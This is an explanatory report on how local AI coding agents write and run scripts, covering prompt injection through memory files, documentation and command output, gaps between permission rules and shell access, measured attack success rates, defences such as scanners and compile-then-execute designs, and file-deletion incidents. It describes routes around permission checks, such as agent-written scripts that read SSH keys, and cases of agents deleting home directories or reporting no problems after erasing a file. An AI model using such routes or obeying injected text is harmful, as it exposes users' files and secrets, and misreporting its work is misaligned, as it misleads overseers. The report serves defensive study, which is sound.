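# Prompt injection and faulty code in AI agents that write and run scripts on a local machine

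## How an agent writes a script and runs it

An AI coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it reports the task done. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, and Cursor. Programmers use them to write, test and repair software, and other people use them for data analysis, system administration and everyday chores. Many of these agents are local, meaning they work directly on the user's computer and files.

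An agent can do many jobs fastest by writing a script, a short program that it saves to disk and then runs. Most of these scripts do what the user wanted, but some do harm, either because hostile text steered the model or because the model made a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such harm, including erased home directories and leaked credentials.

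### The loop and the harness

A language model only produces text. It can propose a shell command but not run one, as OpenAI notes in an account of its programming interface, so every agent needs a second part, which developers call the harness, to run the commands on a real machine. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model it uses. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers and the harness on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Local shell*, the company's interface only returns instructions, and the commands run in the developer's own environment.

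*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do, the current directory and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message, which ends the turn, or issues a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the shell tool in Codex, the arguments include the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Whatever the model has read along the way is in the same prompt as the user's request, so a sentence in a project file can influence what the model does next.

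### Two routes to the same files

Harnesses offer two kinds of tool for working with files. The first kind, built-in file tools, can read, write or search files. The harness's own code performs the operation, so it has the exact path and, for a write, the complete new text. The edit tool in Claude Code, for example, takes an old passage and a new one, and normally rejects the edit unless the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Performing the operation itself also lets the harness enforce a rule such as "never read this folder".

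The shell tool passes a line of text to the same command interpreter that people use in a terminal window. In Claude Code, each command runs in a separate process, according to Anthropic's tools reference. The line can call outside programs whose behavior the harness does not control, so, as Zhong and colleagues point out, path rules on the built-in tools do not carry over. Agents still depend on the shell because the built-in tools cover only a fixed set of operations. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code now leaves out its own search tools by default, and the model searches with the ordinary `find` and `grep` commands instead.

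The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that a control on one of these routes, the built-in tools or the shell, does not automatically cover the other. For example, a rule against reading the folder of SSH keys, the files that log a user in to other computers, stops the built-in reading tool, but UT Austin's lecture slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, list the shell command `cat` as a way around such a rule. Anthropic's current guide to permissions, however, says that Claude Code also applies the rule to file commands it recognises in the shell, including `cat`. It does not apply the rule to a Python or Node script that opens the file itself, so the rule alone would not stop such a script, written by the agent, from reading the keys.

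A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine places on what a process and its children can reach. It can also leave gaps, because it may not cover every tool the agent uses. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the built-in reading tool. Codex's sandbox covers only the Codex shell tool, and Bolin notes that third-party tools must enforce their own limits.

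### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "remove the build output and recompile" in a project whose compiled files sit in a folder called `build`.

1. The harness sends the request to the model, together with the tool definitions and any standing instructions for the project.
2. The model asks to list the directory and read the build configuration. The harness returns both as text. The model now has the name of the folder and the command that compiles the project, `make`.
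3. The model asks the harness to create a file, `rebuild.sh`, with two lines in it. One deletes `build` and the other runs `make`. The harness writes the file. The old build output is still there.
4. The model calls the shell tool with the command `bash rebuild.sh`. The harness compares the command with its rules and may put it to the user, or to a permission classifier, a model that approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place.
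5. If the call passes, the harness starts a shell process. The shell opens the file and works through its lines, starting a new process for each program: `rm` for the deletion, then `make`, which starts the compiler many times over and perhaps some helper scripts that came with a library.
6. These programs print messages. The harness collects the text and adds it to the conversation. The model reads it, then either corrects the script and tries again or tells the user that the job is done.

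In the last step, the model receives what the programs printed, which can be quite different from what they did. For example, `rm` prints nothing on success, whether it removed the right folder or the wrong one. In one of the reports in Zhong and colleagues, an agent announced that no problems had occurred just after it had erased a file. The text may also be incomplete. By default, Claude Code reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output. When a command exceeds its time limit, normally two minutes, the harness moves it to the background, where the script can keep changing files while the model works on something else.

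### The second call names only a file

Steps 3 and 4 are separate tool calls, and the harness decides on each separately. If the model had sent `rm -rf build && make` straight to the shell, the command would have shown both operations. With a script, the command is just `bash rebuild.sh`, whether the file deletes `build` or the user's home directory.

Agents often apply different rules to writing a script and running it. In the comparison of six harnesses by Zhong and colleagues, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode let the model write freely inside the project, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked the user first. Claude Code now starts in auto mode, in which a permission classifier reviews most actions. Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that writes inside the project skip the classifier because users can review them later through version control, which records successive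 versions of a project's files. A script can therefore be saved without review, and if the check at launch considers only the command, the script also runs without review. To prevent this, Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the contents of a file that the agent wrote and then runs. A user who is asked to approve `python3 setup.py` has to open the file to check its contents.

The file can also change between the two calls. A standing rule that allows `bash rebuild.sh` by matching the command's text still applies after someone has rewritten the script. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command with "don't ask again", the saved rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.

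Reading the script shows which commands it runs, but not everything those commands do. `rebuild.sh` calls `make`, and what `make` does depends on other files. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the routine command for compiling a program in Rust. If the project depends on a malicious library, that library's build script can read the user's SSH key and alter the shell's settings. Someone who read only the command, or a script containing it, would not see any of this.

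### What the process can reach

Operating systems mostly grant access by user account. A new process runs under the account of the process that started it, so the shell inherits the user's rights from the harness, and `rm`, `make` and the compiler inherit them from the shell. The agent has no separate account. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that every component of a local agent's own software runs with these same rights, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one of them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do whatever the user can do from the command line.

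On an ordinary laptop without a sandbox, a script can therefore reach:

- personal files, including documents that have nothing to do with the project;
- keys and passwords in files, such as SSH keys, the access keys of cloud services and the `.env` files in which programmers keep a project's secrets;
- the browser's data folder, with history and login cookies, although some browsers encrypt part of it;
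- the network, for uploads as well as downloads;
- the settings of other programs, including the file of commands that the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

Access to settings allows deferred execution, in which code the agent writes now runs later, often outside the controls that applied when it was written. For example, a line in the shell's start-up file may run the next morning, when the agent is no longer running. With ordinary user rights, the script normally cannot read another person's account or replace parts of the operating system without an administrator's password, but it can reach the user's own account, which holds most of what people would hate to lose.

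In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Codex and Cursor sandboxed shell commands by default and offered to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, while users of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot had to turn a sandbox on. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the Claude Code sandbox lets commands write only to the working directory, but by default they can still read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

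### Five places for a check

Controls can be placed at five points on the path from text to effect. "Effect" here means the files a command changes, the secrets it reads, and the connections it makes.

| Point on the path | A check that can stand there | When it acts | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A scanner for hostile instructions in files, web pages and command output | Before the script exists | The text of that material |
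| The file write | A rule on paths, or a scanner that reads the new file | Before launch | The path and the full contents |
| The launch | Rules on commands, an approval prompt, a permission classifier | At run time, before the first process starts | The command text, and the script only if the check looks it up |
| System calls during the run | A sandbox | At run time, on each access | The actual file or network address |
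| The effects afterwards | A comparison of files before and after, with a way to undo | After the run | The changes that took place |

A system call is a program's request to the core of the operating system to open a file, start another program or make a connection. A script must make a system call to open a file, even if its text is disguised, and the operating system can block the call.

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. A static check judges a command or script from its text, without running it. A run-time gate decides, at launch or during execution, whether an action may proceed or its effects may stay. An approval prompt is a run-time gate because it appears at launch and can prevent the process from starting. But it also resembles a static check, and often a poor one, because the person approving may see only the command, while a scanner would read the script file.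 Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code. The harness allows or refuses a command in advance, going by its text and, in auto mode, by the classifier's verdict. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the limit holds even when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt in which the command is much more complicated than its effect. A user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex requested approval for a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, edited it in place and then searched it to confirm the change. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can write. By contrast, `python3 setup.py` is short and unremarkable, but there is no limit to what it can do.

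Observing a script's effects also has limits. A sandbox that allows writes to the project lets a script delete the source code as well as `build`, because it has no information about which deletion the user intended. A review after the run shows which was deleted, and the user can restore it from a saved copy, but the review comes too late to stop a key from leaving the machine. The undo function in Claude Code covers only changes to files, so it cannot restore a remote database.

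### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic names four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is an overeager action, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In the rebuild example, compilation might fail and the script might also clear a cache that the user's other projects share. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how far the damage reaches. It might assume `build` holds only disposable output when a colleague keeps finished releases there. The third is prompt injection, where text the agent reads leads the model to act against the user's wishes, for example by adding a line to the script that the user never asked for. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it tests every model for misalignment but was not seeing it in practice.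 This report covers the first three.

The cause matters more to some checks than to others. Scanning what the model reads can only help against prompt injection, because faulty code and overeager actions involve no hostile text. A sandbox blocks forbidden access whatever the cause. Overeager actions are hard to detect from the command or script alone. Clearing a cache, for example, is normal for a build script, so a check needs the user's request to determine that nobody asked for it.

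## How hostile text becomes a script

A prompt injection begins as ordinary text, such as a paragraph in a project's documentation, a comment under a bug report or a line of error output. The text cannot run by itself, but it becomes dangerous when an agent reads it during a task, mistakes it for part of the task, and writes a script that carries it out with the user's permissions.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

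Most software keeps instructions apart from data. When a web shop looks up a customer by name, a careful programmer sends the database the query and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a name even if someone has typed a database command into the box. A language model receives instructions and data together, in a single sequence of text. Markers show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train their models to give the user's text priority. The database's separation holds for every input, but training only makes a model tend to favor the user's text, and the strength of that tendency depends on wording and context.

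Better training narrows this gap but doesn't close it, partly because a useful agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. If a project's documentation gives a setting that `make` needs, the user wants the agent to apply it. Whether the agent should follow a given sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user would want, and the agent often can't tell either from the sentence itself.

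Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, trace the weakness to the agent's loop. The model reads new material and chooses its next action in a single step, so it is reading a stranger's text as it decides what to do. An agent can rarely avoid such text. One that summarises product reviews, for example, has to read them. The researchers liken the hijacked agent to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate rights on the outsider's behalf.

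Injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the prompt, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into a discount. This matters less on a local machine, since the person at the keyboard already has every permission the agent has. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it, and the user's request is harmless. An injection can also fall between the two, when a user pastes a stranger's text into the prompt and the agent gives it the same authority as the user's own words.

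### Where the text comes from

The most privileged channel is the instruction file. Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` from the project at the start of every session, and other agents load `AGENTS.md`. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) calls these project memory files. An attacker can plant one through a template, a pull request (a proposed change to a project), a compromised account or a compromised library. Developers also fetch such files themselves. The rule files used in the experiments in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came from a public collection that more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred.

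| Channel | Who can put text there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Contributors to the project, authors of shared templates and rule collections | At the start of a session |
| Documentation and code comments | Contributors, authors of libraries | While exploring the project |
| Issues and pull requests | On many public projects, anyone with an account | When the user wants a bug fixed or a change reviewed |
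| Web pages | The site's owner, and often visitors who comment | While looking something up |
| Error messages and other command output | Authors of any program that runs, and anyone whose data it prints | After a command |
| Plug-ins | The plug-in's author, and whoever supplies its data | In tool descriptions and results |

Error messages are an easily overlooked source of hostile text. Even if one programmer wrote every line of a project, its log can include a name or message that a stranger submitted, and the harness adds that output to the prompt.

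Agents can also pass hostile text to one another. A main agent may hand part of a job to a subagent, a second loop with its own conversation. Anthropic explains that the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in that conversation, so a task that began with an injection can look fully authorised. A subagent that starts out harmless may also read hostile text and return a corrupted result to the main agent.

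### From a sentence to a running script

Suppose the compilation fails in the earlier rebuild example, and the agent opens the documentation of a library the project uses, where an attacker has inserted an extra "set-up step". If the model accepts the step, it writes `rebuild.sh` with a line for that step in addition to the two lines the job needs, then calls `bash rebuild.sh` as before.

After hostile text changes the agent's plan, the hostile step looks like the agent's own work. The tool call that writes the file comes from the same model as every other call in the session, and it may include a sensible explanation. A check that looks only for suspicious phrases in incoming text has already run by this point, so later checks have to examine the action itself.

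An attack succeeds only if the agent reads the hostile text, adopts its instructions, writes the script and runs it. The chance of success is the chance of the first stage multiplied by the chance of each later stage given the ones before it. Laboratory tests usually guarantee the first stage by placing the text where the agent will read it, so their success rates measure how often attacks succeed after the agent encounters them, not how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary work.

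An agent can also write harmful code without running it. Liu and colleagues tested whether banning direct terminal commands would stop their attacks. They injected instructions to put the harmful command in a program file instead, and the resulting code contained the harmful pattern in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). Such code can run later, when the developer starts the program as part of normal work, without an approval prompt from the agent.

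### Scripts that work but are insecure

An openly harmful script does something the user never wanted, such as uploading a key. A later check can detect this from the script's text, its system calls or its effects.

An insecure script does what the user asked but omits a safeguard. It might copy incoming data into memory without checking that the data fits. The program compiles, passes its tests and touches no forbidden file. The harm comes when somebody feeds it hostile input, perhaps months later and on another machine.

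Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether a planted memory file could produce code of this second kind. They chose 12 classes of weakness and wrote two files for each. One file recommended leaving out defensive checks, as if this were good engineering practice, and the other insisted on leaving them out. Neither mentioned security or attacks. They gave 36 tasks to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, an open-source harness, with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each task was to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project, once without a memory file and once with each version. They counted a result as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the faulty code no longer set off an error detector.

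The files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. No change exceeded three tasks, and the researchers needed a shift of at least six to rule out chance. They also compared 204 pairs of results, each with one result produced with the file and one without. In 30 pairs only one result was secure, and these were split evenly between results with the file and results without it.

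Chance alone would produce that even split, but the study was too small to rule out a harmful effect from the files. Even if all 204 pairs were independent, a true loss of about five percentage points would still fit these counts. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs could hide an effect. On the other hand, the planted file was the only instruction file in the project, which should have made the attacker's job easier. The study measured only the code, not whether a memory file can make an agent run harmful commands or leak data.

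The agents differed more in what they disclosed. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote that it had left out checks because `CLAUDE.md` told it to, and warned of the resulting weakness. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never open. Recognising the attack did not reliably help. DeepSeek once described the file as "an adversarial instruction trying to make me write unsafe code", resolved to ignore it, and still wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file. Of the 18 sessions in which the model called the file an attack in its reasoning, three produced less secure code than the run without the file, and two produced more secure code.

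A clean final message and passing tests are both weak evidence that an agent's work is secure. In every condition, between 80 and 92% of results passed the projects' functional tests, but about one in seven pairs of results differed in security. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to review memory files as carefully as code and to run security tests on what agents write.

### How often attacks worked in 2025

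Openly harmful instructions worked far more often in the first large test of coding editors. Liu and colleagues built AIShellJack, a test framework with 314 hostile instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do after breaking in. They hid the instructions in rule files and asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to tidy up a project. They switched off approval prompts, so the editors could run any command immediately.

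In Cursor's automatic mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. When the researchers compared editors and models on one of the projects, success rates ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode. The editor mattered as well as the model. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot.

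The scoring somewhat favored the attacker, because a partial match with the intended command could count as success. Still, a manual check of 339 results matched the automatic verdict in 99.1% of cases, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. The wording of the injected text mattered a great deal. On a smaller set of 20 attacks, most versions succeeded at least 15 times, but two with less persuasive framing succeeded once or not at all. Changing the user's request had little effect.

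These rates were measured on the models and editors of mid-2025, so they aren't reliable estimates for a current agent. They still show what happened when a harness had no approval prompts and relied on the model itself to resist injected instructions.

### How often attacks work now

The most detailed comparison of current agents comes from a vendor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The firm ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could hurt the user, such as leaking sensitive data.

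None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19.03% in its Full Access mode.

The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode's permission classifier, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09% without auto mode or any other added safeguard. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for the added safeguards to stop. The difference between Codex's two modes is more informative, because about 70% fewer attacks succeeded with Auto-review than in Full Access.

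The comparison has several limitations. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the reported set, so none of the reported models faced attacks tuned to it, as a determined attacker's would be. The firm also gave both harnesses its own identical browser connection, so the test left out the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their browser extensions. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so the overall 5.83% may be a poor estimate of the risk to a Codex user who works only with local files. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

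#### What zero successes can show

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 720, the bound is about 0.4%, but this assumes that the ten runs of each scenario are independent. A model that recognises a trick in the first run will probably recognise it in the other nine. If all ten runs of each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4%. The appropriate figure lies between the two.

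The gap matters when an attacker can plant text in many places. Over a hundred independent encounters, the chance of at least one success is about one in three if the true success rate is 0.4%, and nearly certain if it is 4%.

Both bounds also apply only to attacks like the 72 in the sample, and a different kind of attack can succeed much more often. According to a machine-written summary in SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison posted in August 2026 about an injection that reportedly got past Opus 5 in auto mode in 80% of runs. Even if this second-hand report is accurate, it does not contradict the zero, which is an average over a fixed set of attacks, while the 80% is for a single attack that someone found to work.

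#### Figures from system cards

The table gives figures from three of Anthropic's system cards, the reports on tests and risks that developers publish with new models. The figures are Anthropic's own results for its models and a rival's. VentureBeat reported the first set, and Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reported the second. The security writer Schneier (2026) reported the third in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. That set is from a benchmark of indirect injection by the security firm Gray Swan.

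| Model and date of card | Setting | Attacker | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
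| Claude Opus 4.8, same card | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 attempt | 0.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same card | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier |

An adaptive attacker sees the result of each attempt and changes the next one. Defences generally do worse against such attackers than against a fixed list of attacks, so a success rate means little unless we also know how many attempts the attacker made and how freely they could adjust them.

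Coding has so far been safer than work in graphical interfaces, where the model relies on screenshots. The coding figures do not form a trend, though. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher rate, probably as much because the test was harder as because the model is weaker. Rates from different cards don't belong in one ranking.

More recent models continue the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test listed. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models tested, which is a separate risk because those requests come from the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and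 computer use. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical tasks. Most of these tests ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in simulated office work, though PromptArmor, like other security vendors, has an interest in showing that attacks succeed. OpenAI itself conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Someone setting up an agent can reasonably expect a current model to ignore most crude injections, but should still plan for one to get through.

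### Scanning text before the model reads it

A defence can first act when outside text enters the conversation. In auto mode, Anthropic scans file contents, web pages, command output and the results of outside tools with a detector it calls a prompt-injection probe. If a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to what the user asked for.

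This arrangement limits the harm from false alarms. If the probe flags a harmless manual, the agent can still read it, whereas a filter that removed the page might leave the agent unable to finish the job. But the warning is also text in the same sequence, and the model may not act on it. In the DeepSeek sessions in the memory-file study, the model identified the attack without a warning and wrote insecure code anyway.

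The probe also complements the permission classifier, which never receives tool results. Hostile text in a web page therefore cannot influence the classifier directly, but it can hijack the main agent, which may then propose an action that looks acceptable. An attacker has to get past the probe, steer the agent, and produce a tool call that the classifier classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode give no separate miss rate or false-block rate for the probe, so readers cannot tell from them how much protection it adds.

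Scanners are likely to miss text that resembles normal project guidance. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that a keyword filter would not have flagged their files. They plan to test a model that reviews the instructions in a memory file before a session starts, and to measure how many legitimate files it wrongly flags. Anthropic describes its probe as scanning tool results, but Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` at the start of a session without the model requesting it, so the probe may not cover that file. Reviewing changes to it separately is a sensible precaution.

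### Fixing the program before reading anything hostile

A stricter approach does not leave the decision to the model when hostile text arrives. Chow and colleagues describe CaMeL, a 2025 design, as an early example. In CaMeL, a model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside material, and an interpreter then runs the program. Text from emails or web pages can fill the program's variables, but it cannot add new steps.

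Baya, which Chow and colleagues presented in November 2026, applies this compile-then-execute idea to web agents. Suppose a user wants to add the best-rated headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. Baya writes a Python program that fetches the products, filters them by price, sorts them by rating and adds the first one to the cart. It tests the program on invented data, and a separate component then runs it on the live site. A review with a hidden instruction to change the user's password has no effect, because the program contains no step for changing passwords. If the program fails, the model that wrote it receives only a restricted error report, because a full report could contain an injection.

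The researchers who built Baya compared it with two other agents. On WASP, a set of prompt-injection tests for web agents, no attack succeeded against Baya. Attacks succeeded in 16.2% of cases against an ordinary agent with access to the same website operations, and in 25.5% against one that used only the browser. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, compared with 66.7% and 55.1% for the other two, but took about 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60. The researchers also had to prepare a documented list of operations for every website by hand.

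Under this guarantee, an attacker cannot add a step but can still influence the data within the permitted steps, a limit that matters for scripts. For example, the attacker could make a counterfeit product look like the best choice. Chow and colleagues call this outcome manipulation and do not aim to prevent it.

#### Why this fits coding poorly

A shopping agent can know the available operations before it looks at any product, but a coding agent usually learns what to do by reading. It has to open the source files to find a fault, and each error message may change the next edit. Chow and colleagues say that compile-then-execute cannot support tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content, such as a request to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. "Make the failing tests pass" is a similar request, with the error output in place of the email. An earlier analysis that they cite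 found no such tasks in WebArena, the source of their own test set. This helps to explain why the design did well there.

Even the simple rebuild job is vulnerable when its steps are fixed in advance. The program could read the name of the output folder from the build configuration, delete that folder, and run the compile command given there. An attacker who controls the configuration then chooses which folder the program deletes and which command it runs. In Baya, such outcome manipulation does limited harm because the manipulated value goes into a narrow, documented operation, such as adding a product to a cart. A shell command is itself a program, so an attacker who controls a variable that holds one can do anything the user can do.

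Some coding jobs fit the design. Renaming a function throughout a project or running a formatter on every file needs no decision based on what the files contain. A harness could also give an outside web page to a second model that has no tools, and accept only a version number in return. For other jobs, the designer has to treat part of the project as trusted and let the agent plan from it. The user's own source code is the obvious candidate, but a project also contains libraries, copied examples and merged contributions. Version control may not reveal which passages came from outsiders, because it can list the colleague who merged a passage instead of the stranger who wrote it.

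## How a model's own mistake becomes a harmful script

A script can erase a home directory even without prompt injection. The model gets a path wrong, assumes a failed command succeeded or misjudges what a folder contains, and the harness runs the script with the user's permissions. A person who makes the same mistake in a terminal usually runs one command at a time and checks the result. An agent may make it in the middle of a script, run twenty lines in a second and get no error message, because the deletion succeeded.

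### An empty variable, line by line

Suppose the agent in the rebuild example decides not to write the folder's name into the script. Instead, the script looks the name up in the project's configuration file, which is sensible if the name might change:

```
#!/bin/bash
OUT=$(grep '^output=' build.conf | cut -d= -f2)
rm -rf "$OUT"/*
make
```

The first line selects the bash shell. The second searches `build.conf` for a line that starts with `output=` and stores whatever follows the equals sign in the variable `OUT`. If the file contains `output=build`, the variable holds `build`. In the third line, the shell replaces `"$OUT"` with that value and the asterisk with a list of the folder's contents, then passes the list to `rm`. The option `-r` makes `rm` delete folders along with everything in them, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. The fourth line compiles the project.

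If a colleague has renamed the setting to `output_dir`, the search finds nothing and `OUT` is empty, which bash accepts without an error. The third line becomes `rm -rf /*`, where the asterisk stands for every top-level folder on the computer. Most system folders survive because they belong to the administrator, but the user's own files are deleted. The usual Linux version of `rm` refuses to delete `/` itself, but that doesn't help here because the shell turns `/*` into a list of names such as `/etc` and `/home` before `rm` runs.

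One line before the deletion would have stopped the script:

```
: "${OUT:?no output folder in build.conf}"
```

The `:?` makes bash print the message and quit if the variable is missing or empty. The colon at the start is a command that does nothing, and is there only so that bash evaluates the variable.

Two popular safety settings would not have caught the error. `set -u` stops a script that uses an unset variable, but this script had set `OUT` to an empty string. `set -e` stops a script when a command fails, but bash normally counts a pipeline as successful if its last command succeeds, and `cut` succeeds even when it receives no input. With `set -o pipefail` added, `set -e` also stops the script when an earlier command in the pipeline fails.

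The guard catches an empty variable but not a wrong one. If `OUT` held the path of the user's home directory, the script would pass the guard and delete that directory.

### Wrong paths, wrong variables and bad quoting

In December 2025 a Claude Code user lost most of a Mac's files to one command. Willison (2025) quoted the diagnosis that Claude produced afterwards from the user's log, including the command itself:

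```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three arguments look like ordinary project folders. The fourth is the home directory, because the shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of an argument with that directory's path. No variable is involved, so a check for empty variables would have found nothing wrong.

One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes almost the reverse error. The agent meant to delete a file named `~` but didn't put the name in quotation marks, so the shell expanded it and the agent deleted the home directory. In another report, malformed quoting led a command to wipe an entire drive. The shell can also split an unquoted name that contains a space. If a script contains `rm -rf $OUT` without quotation marks and the folder is named `old build`, the shell passes on two names, `old` and `build`, and `rm` deletes those instead.

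The best-known variable error involved GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported a day later that a Codex agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup before he stopped it. A subagent doing a review had reportedly expanded `$HOME` wrongly and run a recursive deletion on the result.

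The variable `HOME` holds the path of the user's home directory, where many programs look for their settings. Developers sometimes point it at an empty temporary folder so that a test can't touch the real settings, then delete the folder. This is easy to get wrong. In bash, for example, `HOME=/tmp/test make` changes the variable for that one command only, so `rm -rf "$HOME"` on the next line deletes the real home directory.

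OpenAI's Codex team looked into "a handful of reports" of deletions, according to a statement by its leader, Thibault Sottiaux, that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July. The team found that the deletions most commonly happened when the model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake. The users had enabled full access mode and were running Codex without Auto-review, which rejects high-risk actions, and without its sandbox, which OpenAI documents as the default for local use.

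OpenAI did not blame that choice alone. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company said such deletions should not happen even in the unprotected mode. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux's plans to change the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer modes and add safeguards to the harness. He also wrote that the incidents happen "extremely rarely", which is the vendor's own description, given without a count of sessions. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, from a news-summary site, lists the later fixes as an instruction not to reuse system variables for temporary folders, stricter automatic checks on risky deletions, and further training.

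A variable can also hold the value the agent intended and still cause harm when a later line reuses it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude for a script that would clean up after other agents. Claude Opus 4.8 then tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets, including the home directory. The script passed, but the test's cleanup step used the same variable, which still held the home directory, and deleted it. Guillemot recovered most of his data from version control, session logs and other traces. Before the test, the harness had switched from a stronger model to Opus 4.8 on safety grounds. Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger model might have detected the conflict, though nobody appears to have tested that.

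### A failed step taken as a success

Shell scripts normally keep running after a command fails. If one line is `cd build` and the next is `rm -rf *`, and the `build` folder is missing, the script deletes files in the folder it was already in, which is usually the project's main folder. With `cd build && rm -rf *`, the deletion runs only if the `cd` command succeeds.

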